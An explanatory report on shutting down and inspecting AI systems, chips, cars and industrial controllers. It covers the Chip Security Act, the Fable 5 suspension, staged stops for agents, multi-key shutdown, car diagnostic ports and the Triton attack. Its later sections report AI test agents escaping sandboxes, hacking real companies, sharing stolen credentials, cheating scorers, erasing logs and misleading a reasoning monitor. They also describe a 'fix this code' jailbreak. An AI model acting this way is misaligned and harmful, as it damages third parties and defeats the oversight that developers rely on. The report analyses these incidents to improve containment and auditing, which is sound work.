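Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The government would hold copies of the keys so that police could listen to calls. Nvidia says that the design had basic flaws, created a central target and destroyed users' confidence. The best-known flaw, however, let users block police access. Each call carried a data field that helped police find the right key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected that field, so about one in 65,536 random fields would pass. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed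 that a user could try random fields until one passed and then make encrypted calls that the police could not decrypt.

Blaze's method let users escape the control, but it did not let criminals listen to anyone. Smugglers could escape a chip kill switch in the same way, because they have the chip in hand, plenty of time and a strong reason to remove the switch. A hospital that bought its chips legally would still have the switch and the risk that comes with it.

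### Checking where a chip is

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say Nvidia is arguing against something they never proposed. The bill, introduced in the House on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), aims to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China by making exporters verify where the chips are.

The most discussed method times a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted *landmark server* at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. A fresh random number in each message prevents anyone from recording the reply in advance. The server then measures the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the distance d to the chip satisfies

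d ≤ 300 × t / 2 km.

If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply 2 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 300 km away. For a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI-safety advocacy group, says the method can place a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). That requires a reply within about half a millisecond, including the chip's computing time, so the servers must be close to the data centres. Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

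A smuggler can increase the network delay used to check a chip's location but cannot reduce it, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one in Malaysia unless someone extracts its secret key and installs a copy on a computer in Malaysia. However, an attacker who slows the network can make a chip that never moved look as if it had left the country. If the check only prompts an inquiry, this false alarm leads to a phone call or an inspection, but if the check shut the chip down automatically, the same trick would be a denial-of-service attack on a data centre. This is a good reason to keep location checks separate from shutdown, even if nobody distrusts the government or the manufacturer.

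Both sides overstate what the bill says about kill switches. CAIS Action Fund claims that it "explicitly forbids" them. The clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so a manufacturer could still install one. (Geofencing would make a chip work only in approved territory.) The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the bill, points to a section of the Senate version that orders a feasibility study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center concludes that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch. The section requires only a study, though it does suggest that some legislators want to keep the option of a kill switch open.

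On the Clipper comparison, CAIS Action Fund has the stronger argument. Location software needs no new hardware and cannot read what the chip is computing, whereas Clipper was meant to give the police access to private calls. But the group also says that the chip's owner would control the software, and the owner may be the smuggler. If the owner can turn the software off, the only sign that a chip has been smuggled is that it doesn't respond, which could also be due to a broken network connection. June 2026 amendment text published by the House Rules Committee covers evidence of attempts to disable or spoof the mechanism and allows reasonable time to verify or repair it.

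The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law raises another objection, which separating location from shut-off does not fully answer. Manufacturers would sell the same chips to American military and infrastructure operators, so a flaw in the location software could reveal where those chips are or give an attacker a way in. Sites with no outside network connection could avoid the software, because the bill also accepts physical audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners may be able to predict the "periodic" audits the bill calls for. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, because an owner who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive.

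The dispute over feasibility has narrowed. In March 2026 the US Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Around the start of December, Nvidia said it would require foreign *neoclouds*, companies that rent out AI computing power, to use software that can report a chip's location for US government audits.

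Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports this announcement and the latest progress of the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026. In early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence package. The bill was then close to becoming law, but Congress still had to pass the package.

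### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A company that hosts a model can shut it down without special hardware by refusing to answer requests. The dispute in this case is over who may order the shutdown and on what evidence.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after receiving an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the directive came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. The order also covered Mythos 5 and barred Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company's other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the suspension lasted about 18 days.

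Anthropic says that the letter gave no details and that officials described a jailbreak only verbally, but it later traced the order to the report by Amazon's researchers. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues, the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

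This is largely the account of a company defending its product. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* notes that the order came without a detailed public explanation, and relays press reports that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Amazon's report explains why the government acted when it did, but perhaps not all of the government's concerns.

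Customers lost access to the model, and some lost money, but nobody has published a total for the losses. NDTV quotes Indian executives describing an operational shock and disrupted business processes, but it doesn't name a company that measured its losses. Few firms could have rebuilt critical work around the model in three days, and those that had could switch to an older one. Many individuals had bought upgrades to try Fable 5. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded between 9 and 14 June. Judging by users' posts, customers in the EU, who have a 14-day right to cancel, got their money back more often than Americans did.

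About 100 security professionals signed an open letter saying that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. They may be right, but the letter gives no count of attacks that succeeded because of the suspension. Evidence that the suspension hindered attackers is also thin, since they could get the same help from models that stayed online. The episode therefore doesn't establish antagonism between safety and security, but it does show that a shutdown can affect users far beyond its target when the provider cannot tell groups of users apart.

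If a report of one narrow jailbreak is enough to get a model withdrawn worldwide, a competitor or a hostile state could provoke a shutdown by looking for a jailbreak and reporting it. Nothing indicates that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had such a motive. As a partial remedy, Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. Amazon's method would score very low for added capability. A government that had to publish such a score before ordering a shutdown would be harder to mislead, but it would also act more slowly in a real emergency.

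### What a safe state means for an agent

Withdrawing a model also stops the agents that run on it, unless their software switches to another model. An agent may be halfway through an important task when it stops, whereas a chatbot cut off mid-sentence does no harm.

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. For each invoice, it tells the bank to send the money and then marks the invoice as paid. If someone shuts the agent down between those two steps, the money has been sent but the company's records still show a debt, so the agent may pay again when it is restarted. The agent's bank password still works after the shutdown, so anyone who copied it can keep using it. The agent may also have started *sub-agents*, which are other agents that do parts of the job, and these do not necessarily stop when the first agent does.

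An agent is therefore in a safe state only when somebody has finished, reversed or at least listed every open transaction, none of its credentials work, and no sub-agent or scheduled job is still running. A staged stop could reach that state as follows.

1. Block new actions at the software that connects the agent to its tools. A hijacked agent may ignore an instruction to stop, so the block must not depend on its cooperation.
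2. Stop the sub-agents and cancel scheduled jobs, using a list that the system has kept since the task began.
3. Let an ordinary program, which takes no instructions from the agent, finish or cancel the open transactions within a fixed time. If each payment carries a unique reference number, the bank can reject duplicates.
4. Cancel all the credentials, end the agent's process and check that nothing on the list is still active.
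5. Keep the agent off until a person has reviewed the open items.

The awkward choice is when to cancel the credentials. Cancelling them at once can strand a payment, but leaving them active for another 30 seconds gives a thief time to use them. Suppose that cancelling at once leaves 2,000 euros' worth of mess, and that a hijacker could steal 100,000 euros during the delay (invented figures). If h is the chance that somebody has hijacked the agent, immediate cancellation is better when

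h × 100,000 > 2,000,

that is, when h is above 2%. An operator who sees a program error would normally wait, and one who sees a login from an unknown computer would not.

Better design removes much of this conflict. The company can cancel the agent's broad credential immediately and give the recovery program a narrow one that can only complete or cancel payments already on the list. A thief who holds the old credential then gains nothing from the delay. The hijacker may have added a fraudulent payment to the list before the stop, so a person still has to approve large or unusual payments.

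### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or critical infrastructure, can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This wording implies that stopping a system does not by itself make it safe, but the Act does not define a safe state. On a careful reading, a button that merely ended the payment agent's process would probably not meet the requirement. Article 15 will also require high-risk systems to resist unauthorised interference, and the Act leaves designers to work out how to make the stop both easy to use and secure.

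California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred developers from training the largest models unless they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version under their control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which was realistic because a developer cannot switch off a file on someone else's computer. The clause did not say how many people had to approve a shutdown.

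### How many people must agree

An organisation can divide control over a shutdown so that no single person can order it. One method, *secret sharing*, relies on simple geometry. Let the shutdown code be 7, and draw the line y = 7 + 3x. Give the three key holders the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7, but a single point lies on lines that cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents guessing.)

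Suppose that each holder has a 2% chance of an attacker taking over their key during a year, and a 5% chance of being unreachable when an emergency comes. These figures are illustrative. If the holders' misfortunes are independent and two of the three must agree, then

P(misuse) = 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%,

P(failure to stop) = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

Treating the three holders' risks as independent is optimistic, because the holders may share a login service that one break-in would compromise, or a phone network that one power cut would disable. The table adds a case in which each holder's risks are still 2% and 5%, but half of each risk comes from an event that hits all three at once.

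| Holders who must agree | Misuse, independent | Misuse, half shared | Failure to stop, independent | Failure to stop, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 5.9% | 4.0% | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Three of three | 0.0008% | 1.0% | 14.3% | 9.8% |

Shared causes remove most of the benefit of the extra keys. They make failure to stop 200 times as likely under the one-key rule and misuse more than 1,000 times as likely under the three-key rule. Requiring three signatures instead of two then adds almost no protection against misuse. An attacker can increase the risk further by cutting the phone lines just before the emergency. A compromised holder can also refuse to sign, which raises the three-key rule's rate of failure to stop from 14.3% to 19.3% even without shared causes.

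The best rule depends on the loss from each kind of error. Let M be the loss from a malicious stop and F the loss from failing to stop in an emergency, and assume one emergency a year. With the independent figures, requiring two keys is better than requiring one if F is less than about 8 times M, and better than requiring three if M is less than about 115 times F. Because this range is wide, two of three is a sensible default when nobody can estimate the losses closely.

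The best rule depends on the target. Stopping the payment agent needlessly costs 2,000 euros, while failing to stop it when necessary costs perhaps 100,000, or 50 times as much, so any one of the three holders should be able to halt it. Withdrawing a popular model needlessly may do about as much harm as failing to withdraw it when necessary, so requiring two signatures makes sense. One department issued the Fable 5 order, with a deadline of about 90 minutes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could have been the second signatory. Its researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong.

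A switch that could disable chips in hospitals and air-traffic systems might be so dangerous in the wrong hands that M exceeded 115 times F. The calculation would then require all three signatures, and the switch would fail in about one emergency in seven. Smugglers would also try to remove it from the chips they had stolen. On these assumptions a universal chip switch is not worth having, and Nvidia's conclusion holds even though its article does not distinguish a switch from a location check.

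### Where the three views part

A believer in unification would blame most of the damage on stops that are too crude. Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not check nationality, and stopping an agent strands payments because nobody wrote a recovery program. On this view, even a shutdown switch for chips might be acceptable if each chip had its own key and the command could reach only stolen chips. Someone who holds the trade-off view would reply that no arrangement of keys eliminates both errors, so a named authority has to choose between them and publish its reasons.

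On the separation view, the people who can stop a system should not be the people who run it, and the shutdown mechanism should have its own network and accounts. An intruder who took over the system would then not control its shutdown too. Separation also reduces the shared failures in the table. But a separate shutdown mechanism that nobody uses day to day can break without anyone noticing. For chips, someone who holds this view would probably leave shut-off out of the hardware and let inspectors act on the location reports.

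Drills could settle much of this disagreement. For agents, testers would interrupt copies of a working system at every step, once simulating a program failure and once a stolen password. They would then count duplicate payments, credentials that still worked and sub-agents still running. If a staged stop left none of these in either case, the unification view would be right about agents. If every version that kept thieves out also left payments unfinished, the conflict would be real, and somebody would have to decide whether safety or security took priority.

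Providers could rehearse a model withdrawal by cutting off volunteer customers for an hour without notice. They could measure how many of the customers' agents stop safely, how many switch to another model and what the outage costs. Those figures would replace the executives' impressions of June 2026.

The organisation needs to call key holders unannounced, at night and at weekends, to test whether they can be reached. If each of the three has an independent 5% chance of being unreachable, two or more should be unreachable in about one drill in 138. If that happened twice in 12 monthly drills, the organisation should stop assuming independence, because the chance of such a result would be about 0.3%. Drills cannot measure the 2% chance of compromise as directly, but hiring attackers to try to steal the keys would give some idea of it.

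Auditors could secretly move 60 chips to other countries, with the owners' permission, and see whether the location check detected the moves. If it detected all 60, they could claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of chips moved in that way. They should also slow the network around chips that have not moved and count the false alarms. Any proposal to connect the location check to a shut-off would need that false alarm count first.

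## Access for diagnosis, testing and audit

Checking whether a brake, a safety controller or a guardrail works usually takes more access than using it does. A mechanic has to read a car's stored fault codes and sometimes operate its parts directly. An engineer who services a safety controller has to be able to change its program. An attacker can do a great deal with the same permissions, which usually remain available between inspections.

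### The port under the dashboard

Since the 1996 model year, US rules have required new cars to have a standard diagnostic socket, known as OBD-II, so that emissions inspectors and independent garages can read fault codes from any make. The socket connects to the internal networks that the car's control units use to exchange messages. In the first cars researchers examined, these messages carried no proof of who had sent them, so a tool plugged into the socket could send messages to the brakes much as another component would.

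The more powerful functions, such as reprogramming, have a lock. Under the protocol that most manufacturers use, Unified Diagnostic Services, the tool asks for access and the control unit replies with a number called the *seed*. The tool has to answer with the matching *key*, which it computes from the seed by a secret formula. In 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, published a study of a car whose keys were only 16 bits long and whose units accepted one guess every ten seconds. Trying every key would take

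2¹⁶ × 10 seconds = 655,360 seconds,

or just over seven and a half days. Units in the same car also obeyed a diagnostic command that they were supposed to refuse while the car was moving. With a laptop attached to the port, the researchers could disable the brakes or stop the engine on a closed road.

Sceptics replied that someone sitting in a car can damage it in simpler ways. In 2011 the same group demonstrated attacks through Bluetooth, the car's mobile connection and a garage's diagnostic equipment, none of which required the attacker to be in the car. An attacker who took over a garage's adapter could compromise every car the mechanics later plugged into it. In 2015, researchers at San Diego controlled a Corvette's brakes by sending text messages to a device that an insurer had supplied for the diagnostic port. That summer Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek interfered with a Jeep while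 a journalist was driving it on a motorway. They got in through the internet-connected entertainment system, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

These were demonstrations, so they show what an attacker could do but not how often it happens. Some of the most dangerous commands in the Jeep worked only at low speed. A good design rule is for control units to refuse such commands while the wheels are turning. This would hinder mechanics very little, because most repairs happen in a garage, and it would remove much of the danger to people on the road.

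### Repair access in Massachusetts

Newer cars also send diagnostic data to the manufacturer by radio, through *telematics* systems that bypass the port. Independent garages feared losing access to the data, and in November 2020 about three-quarters of Massachusetts voters approved a law to protect that access. From the 2022 model year, cars with telematics must have a standard, open platform that owners and any garages they authorise can reach through a mobile app. The law covers commands needed for repair as well as data. Car manufacturers sued to block it, partly on security grounds, although their dealers also compete with independent garages for repairs.

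In June 2023 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, told manufacturers that federal safety law overrode the Massachusetts law. It warned that open remote access could let an attacker operate the steering, accelerator or brakes of many vehicles at once. Because of the dispute, Subaru and Kia had already switched off telematics in new cars registered in the state, so some drivers lost a safety feature that calls for help after a crash.

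Two months later, NHTSA agreed that manufacturers could comply by offering access over a short-range link such as Bluetooth. A federal judge rejected the manufacturers' lawsuit in February 2025. An attack over a short-range link is still possible, as the 2011 research had shown with Bluetooth, but the attacker has to come near each car, whereas a flaw in an internet platform could expose a million cars to one person in an afternoon. The drawback is that a garage can no longer examine a car that has broken down 50 miles away. Most of the conflict was about access from a distance, and it shrank considerably once the regulator and the state stopped treating access as all or nothing.

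### Triton and the key left in position

In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders used engineering access to target the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were designed to shut the plant down safely. The security company FireEye reported that December that the intruders had reached the workstation engineers use to program the controllers and had tried to load their own code.

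Each controller has a physical key switch and accepts a new program only when the key is in the "program" position. This is a sound precaution because a remote intruder can't change the program unless someone has turned the key at the cabinet. At this plant, the keys had been left in that position. Leaving them there saves an engineer a walk at the next program change and causes no visible problem until somebody exploits it.

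When the plant shut down in June 2017, staff and the supplier treated it as an equipment fault. It shut down again in August because the controllers' redundant processors had compared their code, found a mismatch and gone to the safe state. This time the investigators found the intruders. FireEye thought the intruders had probably caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage.

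Kriaa's duplicate controller did not make a plant more secure. Redundancy did help security in this case, because the processors checked each other as well as serving as backups. Someone could have discovered the attack two months earlier by investigating the June shutdown as a possible intrusion. Removing the engineers' access would have been a poor solution, because the investigators needed the same access.

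### Models that left their tests

AI developers test a new model's hacking ability before release to learn which guardrails it needs. They run the model as an agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and set it tasks such as breaking into a fictional company's network to retrieve a hidden text. They switch off guardrails that would make the model refuse, since a refusal would hide what it can do. The sandbox then has to provide the protection that the guardrails normally give.

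In 2026 it failed to do so at four developers. The table lists what they disclosed.

| Developer | When | Disclosed | What the models reached | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | 21 July | Hugging Face and accounts at other services | Unknown flaws in a service that the sandbox could reach |
| Anthropic | Four incidents, the earliest in January | 30 July and September | Several organisations | Internet access left open by mistake |
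| OpenAI | Not stated | 4 August | One organisation's website | The same |
| Meta | Not stated | 5 August | One outside service | The same |
| Google | May | 18 September | Three companies | The same |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a legitimate need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them reach an internal package service, which could fetch packages from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and escaped through it. They also used it as a message board, where agents that were supposed to work alone shared stolen credentials and divided up the work.

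The test encouraged this. It included 198 tasks, out of 898 (22%), that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the scorer would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion at Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity that responders traced to the same evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents then overloaded the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message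 board. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The other incidents in the table were simpler, and they shared a supplier. Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv that builds hacking tests, had left environments connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two firms. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, identify Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1 and quote Irregular as confirming that the fault was the one Anthropic had disclosed. One supplier's mistake reached four developers, much as a garage's infected adapter could affect every car the garage served, though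 the supplier acted without malice.

*Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model attacked a real website because the site had the same name as the fictional target. According to *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* (Hindustan Times), the same thing happened at Anthropic and at Google, where Gemini guessed a password to get into the real company's service.

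### What the companies changed

OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk code, so that one flaw should no longer open a path outside. It also extended *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Responders to a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it tested the monitor after the breach, when it already knew what the monitor had to find.

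Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and wrote rules for partners that test models with reduced guardrails. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a partner should check the network before every evaluation, confirm that each task can be solved, and use a live monitor that ends any run that exceeds its scope. Prompts should state the boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a fact that may be false.

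Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. Meta promised a full retrospective. Irregular said it had fixed all known issues. It was also preparing a white paper on containment, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

### When the tested object uses the opening

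Other people can exploit a car's diagnostic port, but the car itself cannot. An AI model under test can look for an opening and use it, and hacking tests reward the persistence this takes. Models can also leave behind tools that later models use, which car components cannot do. In July, agents from a different OpenAI model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in a readable store, and used them to regain administrator access.

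The companies disagree about how much the models are to blame. Google didn't regard its incidents as misalignment, because Gemini stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. Anthropic first described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure, but withdrew that judgement after it investigated for longer and found that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

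In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that isolation fails in one evaluation in 1,000, regardless of what the model does. Mythos 5 would then cause serious harm in about eight evaluations in 10,000, and the newer models in about three. Reducing isolation failures tenfold would prevent more harm than the newer models' better behaviour does. Isolation failures probably also depend on the model, since one that is more inclined to look for gaps will find more of them.

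### Outside evaluators and the weights

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would see far more than a customer does. At the same time, both companies are reducing access to their models' weights. Anthropic has cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold the weights, and OpenAI has moved the weights behind the July attack into restricted storage.

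The conflict depends on what "access" includes, as it did in Massachusetts.

| What the evaluator gets | What it lets the evaluator check | What a thief of the account gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of the model | How guardrails treat the public | Very little |
| Use with the guardrails off | What the model is able to do | A hacking assistant, until the account closes |
| Records of past runs, and interviews with staff | Whether the company's account of an incident is right | Secrets and unfixed flaws mentioned in the records |
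| Experiments on the model's internal state, run on company machines | Whether its written reasoning matches what it computes | Depends on how much data may leave |
| A copy of the weights | All of the above, without the company's help | The model, permanently |

Most audits could do without the access in the last row. Weights are also easier to guard than other secrets because the file is so large. Suppose the file is two terabytes and no more than one gigabyte a day can leave the evaluators' room. Copying the whole file would take 2,000 days, and a thief with eight weeks would get less than 3% of it. The cap would not protect a password, which fits in a single line of an evaluator's report.

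The main argument for wide access is that companies' first accounts of themselves can be wrong. Anthropic, for example, first reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because it had overlooked a set of records that also involved internet access. It discovered those records only while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, so preparing for outside review improved the search before the review began. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

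Two searches can also indicate how much both have missed. Suppose that one team finds 20 faults, a second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all of them, which suggests

20 × 15 / 10 = 30 faults,

of which five are still unknown. The estimate works only if the teams search independently. Both of Anthropic's searches relied on AI models to read the records and may share blind spots, and an outside team with its own methods would give a better figure. If the company lets outsiders see only what its own staff have searched, the estimate tells them nothing about the rest.

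The scope of an investigation matters as much as its depth. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the warnings in May and June or most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. It also leaves out an attack on RubyGems, a software package service. According to Engadget, OpenAI's agents carried out that attack in May and OpenAI revealed it later. Anthropic's wider agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, covers records from outside the incidents' dates and allows employees to share confidential information.

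Google's case also supports wide access. Irregular says it told every affected developer in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google said disclosure had been unnecessary because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This may be true, but no outsider could confirm it.

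The strongest evidence for narrow access is the list of incidents, most of which happened in an outside evaluator's environment. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Every organisation that runs an unguarded model has to contain it as well as the developer would, and a small testing firm may not have the staff to do so. Someone trying to steal the model could also attack an evaluator instead of the developer.

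That evidence is mainly a reason not to let evaluators run unguarded models on their own equipment. It is a much weaker reason to keep them from reading records, interviewing staff or using the developer's machines. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits American and British government testers with materially improving the security of the company's systems. Anthropic chose its testers and benefits from crediting them, but a company has little reason to falsely report that outsiders found flaws in its product.

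### Monitors as targets

A monitor that reads everything an agent does also reads the passwords the agent uses and the documents it opens. An intruder who takes over the monitor may get the secrets of a thousand agents instead of one. Even a monitor that stores nothing would give an intruder valuable access while it is running, and many monitors can also halt the agents they watch.

The incident at Anthropic's evaluation partner included an attack on an inspection tool, though the model had not targeted one. One of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages to check them for malware. The package ran inside the scanner and sent back the company's credentials, which the model used to get further into the company's systems. The scanner had to handle potentially malicious packages, but it did not need the credentials it held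 to check them.

An AI monitor can also be misled by what a model writes. Anthropic tested several monitors after the fact. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but an offline monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their logs, or to insert code into the evaluator's environment, to hide their cheating.

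Much of this risk comes from giving the monitor more data and access than it needs. It can receive a copy of the agent's activity over a one-way connection and hold no passwords. A small separate program can replace each secret with a label before the monitor receives the data, always using the same label for the same secret. The monitor can then detect that an agent is using another agent's login without having access to the login itself. The conflict is harder to remove when the monitor is allowed to stop the agent. OpenAI is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, and anyone able to trigger a false alarm could then stop its research, as forged signals stopped trains in Poland.

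### Credentials that expire

Limiting an evaluator's account to working hours gives anyone who steals its credentials less time to use them. Over an eight-week audit, a credential that always works can be used for 1,344 hours, while one limited to 40 hours a week can be used for 320, a reduction of 76%. This is worthwhile against someone who steals a password and sells it a week later, but the agents in July took only a day to get from exposed Hugging Face credentials into the company's production systems.

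Events in July also showed how expiry can fail completely. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, but within three days the agents had found another way onto the internet. They later obtained the key that signs administrator credentials and could issue themselves new ones at any time. Expiry therefore protects a system only if neither the tested model nor the evaluator can reach the signing key. A developer could test this by planting decoy credentials, letting hired attackers find them, and measuring how long each remains usable and whether anyone can renew one. Credentials last too long if the attackers regularly finish their work before they expire.

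### Inspection on the premises

A company can have evaluators work with the weights on its premises instead of sending the weights out. Like the short-range link for cars, this limits access from a distance. An attacker would have to get into the building or take over one of the company's own machines. But a physical control provides no protection if staff leave it open for convenience, as happened with Triton. The evaluators also depend on the company for equipment and permission, and a company that dislikes a line of inquiry can be slow to set up the computers for it.

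The September pledges are too recent to show how well embedded evaluators work. A fair test would plant known faults in a less sensitive model, whose theft would do little harm, or in its records. One team would look for the faults on site, and another would use a full copy of the model. If the on-site team found nearly as many in the same time, giving evaluators a copy would not be worth the risk. Evaluators should also publish every request for access that the company refused or delayed, because their results will not include faults they were not allowed to look for.

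### Isolated test networks

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but got out through a service the designers had allowed. Both cases support isolation, but the second shows that anything inside the boundary that connects to the outside is part of the boundary.

Occasional checks are a poor way to find out whether isolation holds. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a breach. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have included at least one of them with probability

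1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 4.2%.

Anthropic says it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records, after the runs. Checking each environment once before any run would have taken less work and been much more likely to find the open connection, because the fault was in the configuration and did not depend on what the model did.

Anthropic now asks its partners to run a harder test, in which they tell the model to try to escape its sandbox, and to stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers could put a decoy server between the inner and outer sandboxes and count any contact with it as a failure. A clean result offers limited reassurance, because a model told to escape under supervision may search for a way out differently from one stuck on an impossible task with no one watching.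 The trials should therefore include unsolvable tasks with no mention of escaping.

Isolation also makes the test less realistic. Some attacks need the internet, so a tester who forbids it may underestimate what the model could do for a criminal. Anthropic says it will let partners connect a pre-release model to the internet only where it can work out with them a reliable way to detect and halt runs that leave their scope. Testers could check whether the halt is fast enough by running the model on a copy of part of the internet and counting the actions it completes between leaving its scope and being stopped. They would have to repeat this for each new model before connecting it to real systems, because a result for one model does not carry over to a more capable successor.

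## Monitoring records and confidentiality

After an incident, investigators depend on the records someone chose to keep. Developers owned the records of the escaped test models and could keep them as long as they liked. Records of customers' requests are more sensitive because they contain other people's secrets. Car makers and plant operators faced this problem long before AI providers did.

A car's *event data recorder* keeps only the last few seconds of data on speed, braking and seat belts, and saves them when the car crashes. Investigators can use the data to tell whether the driver braked, but insurers and prosecutors can too. The US Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee, and other people generally need consent or a court's permission to read it. The EU has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024 but does not let them store anything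 that identifies the car or its owner. In December 2024 the US road-safety regulator decided to lengthen the saved period from 5 seconds to 20, because 5 seconds often missed the start of the driver's reaction.

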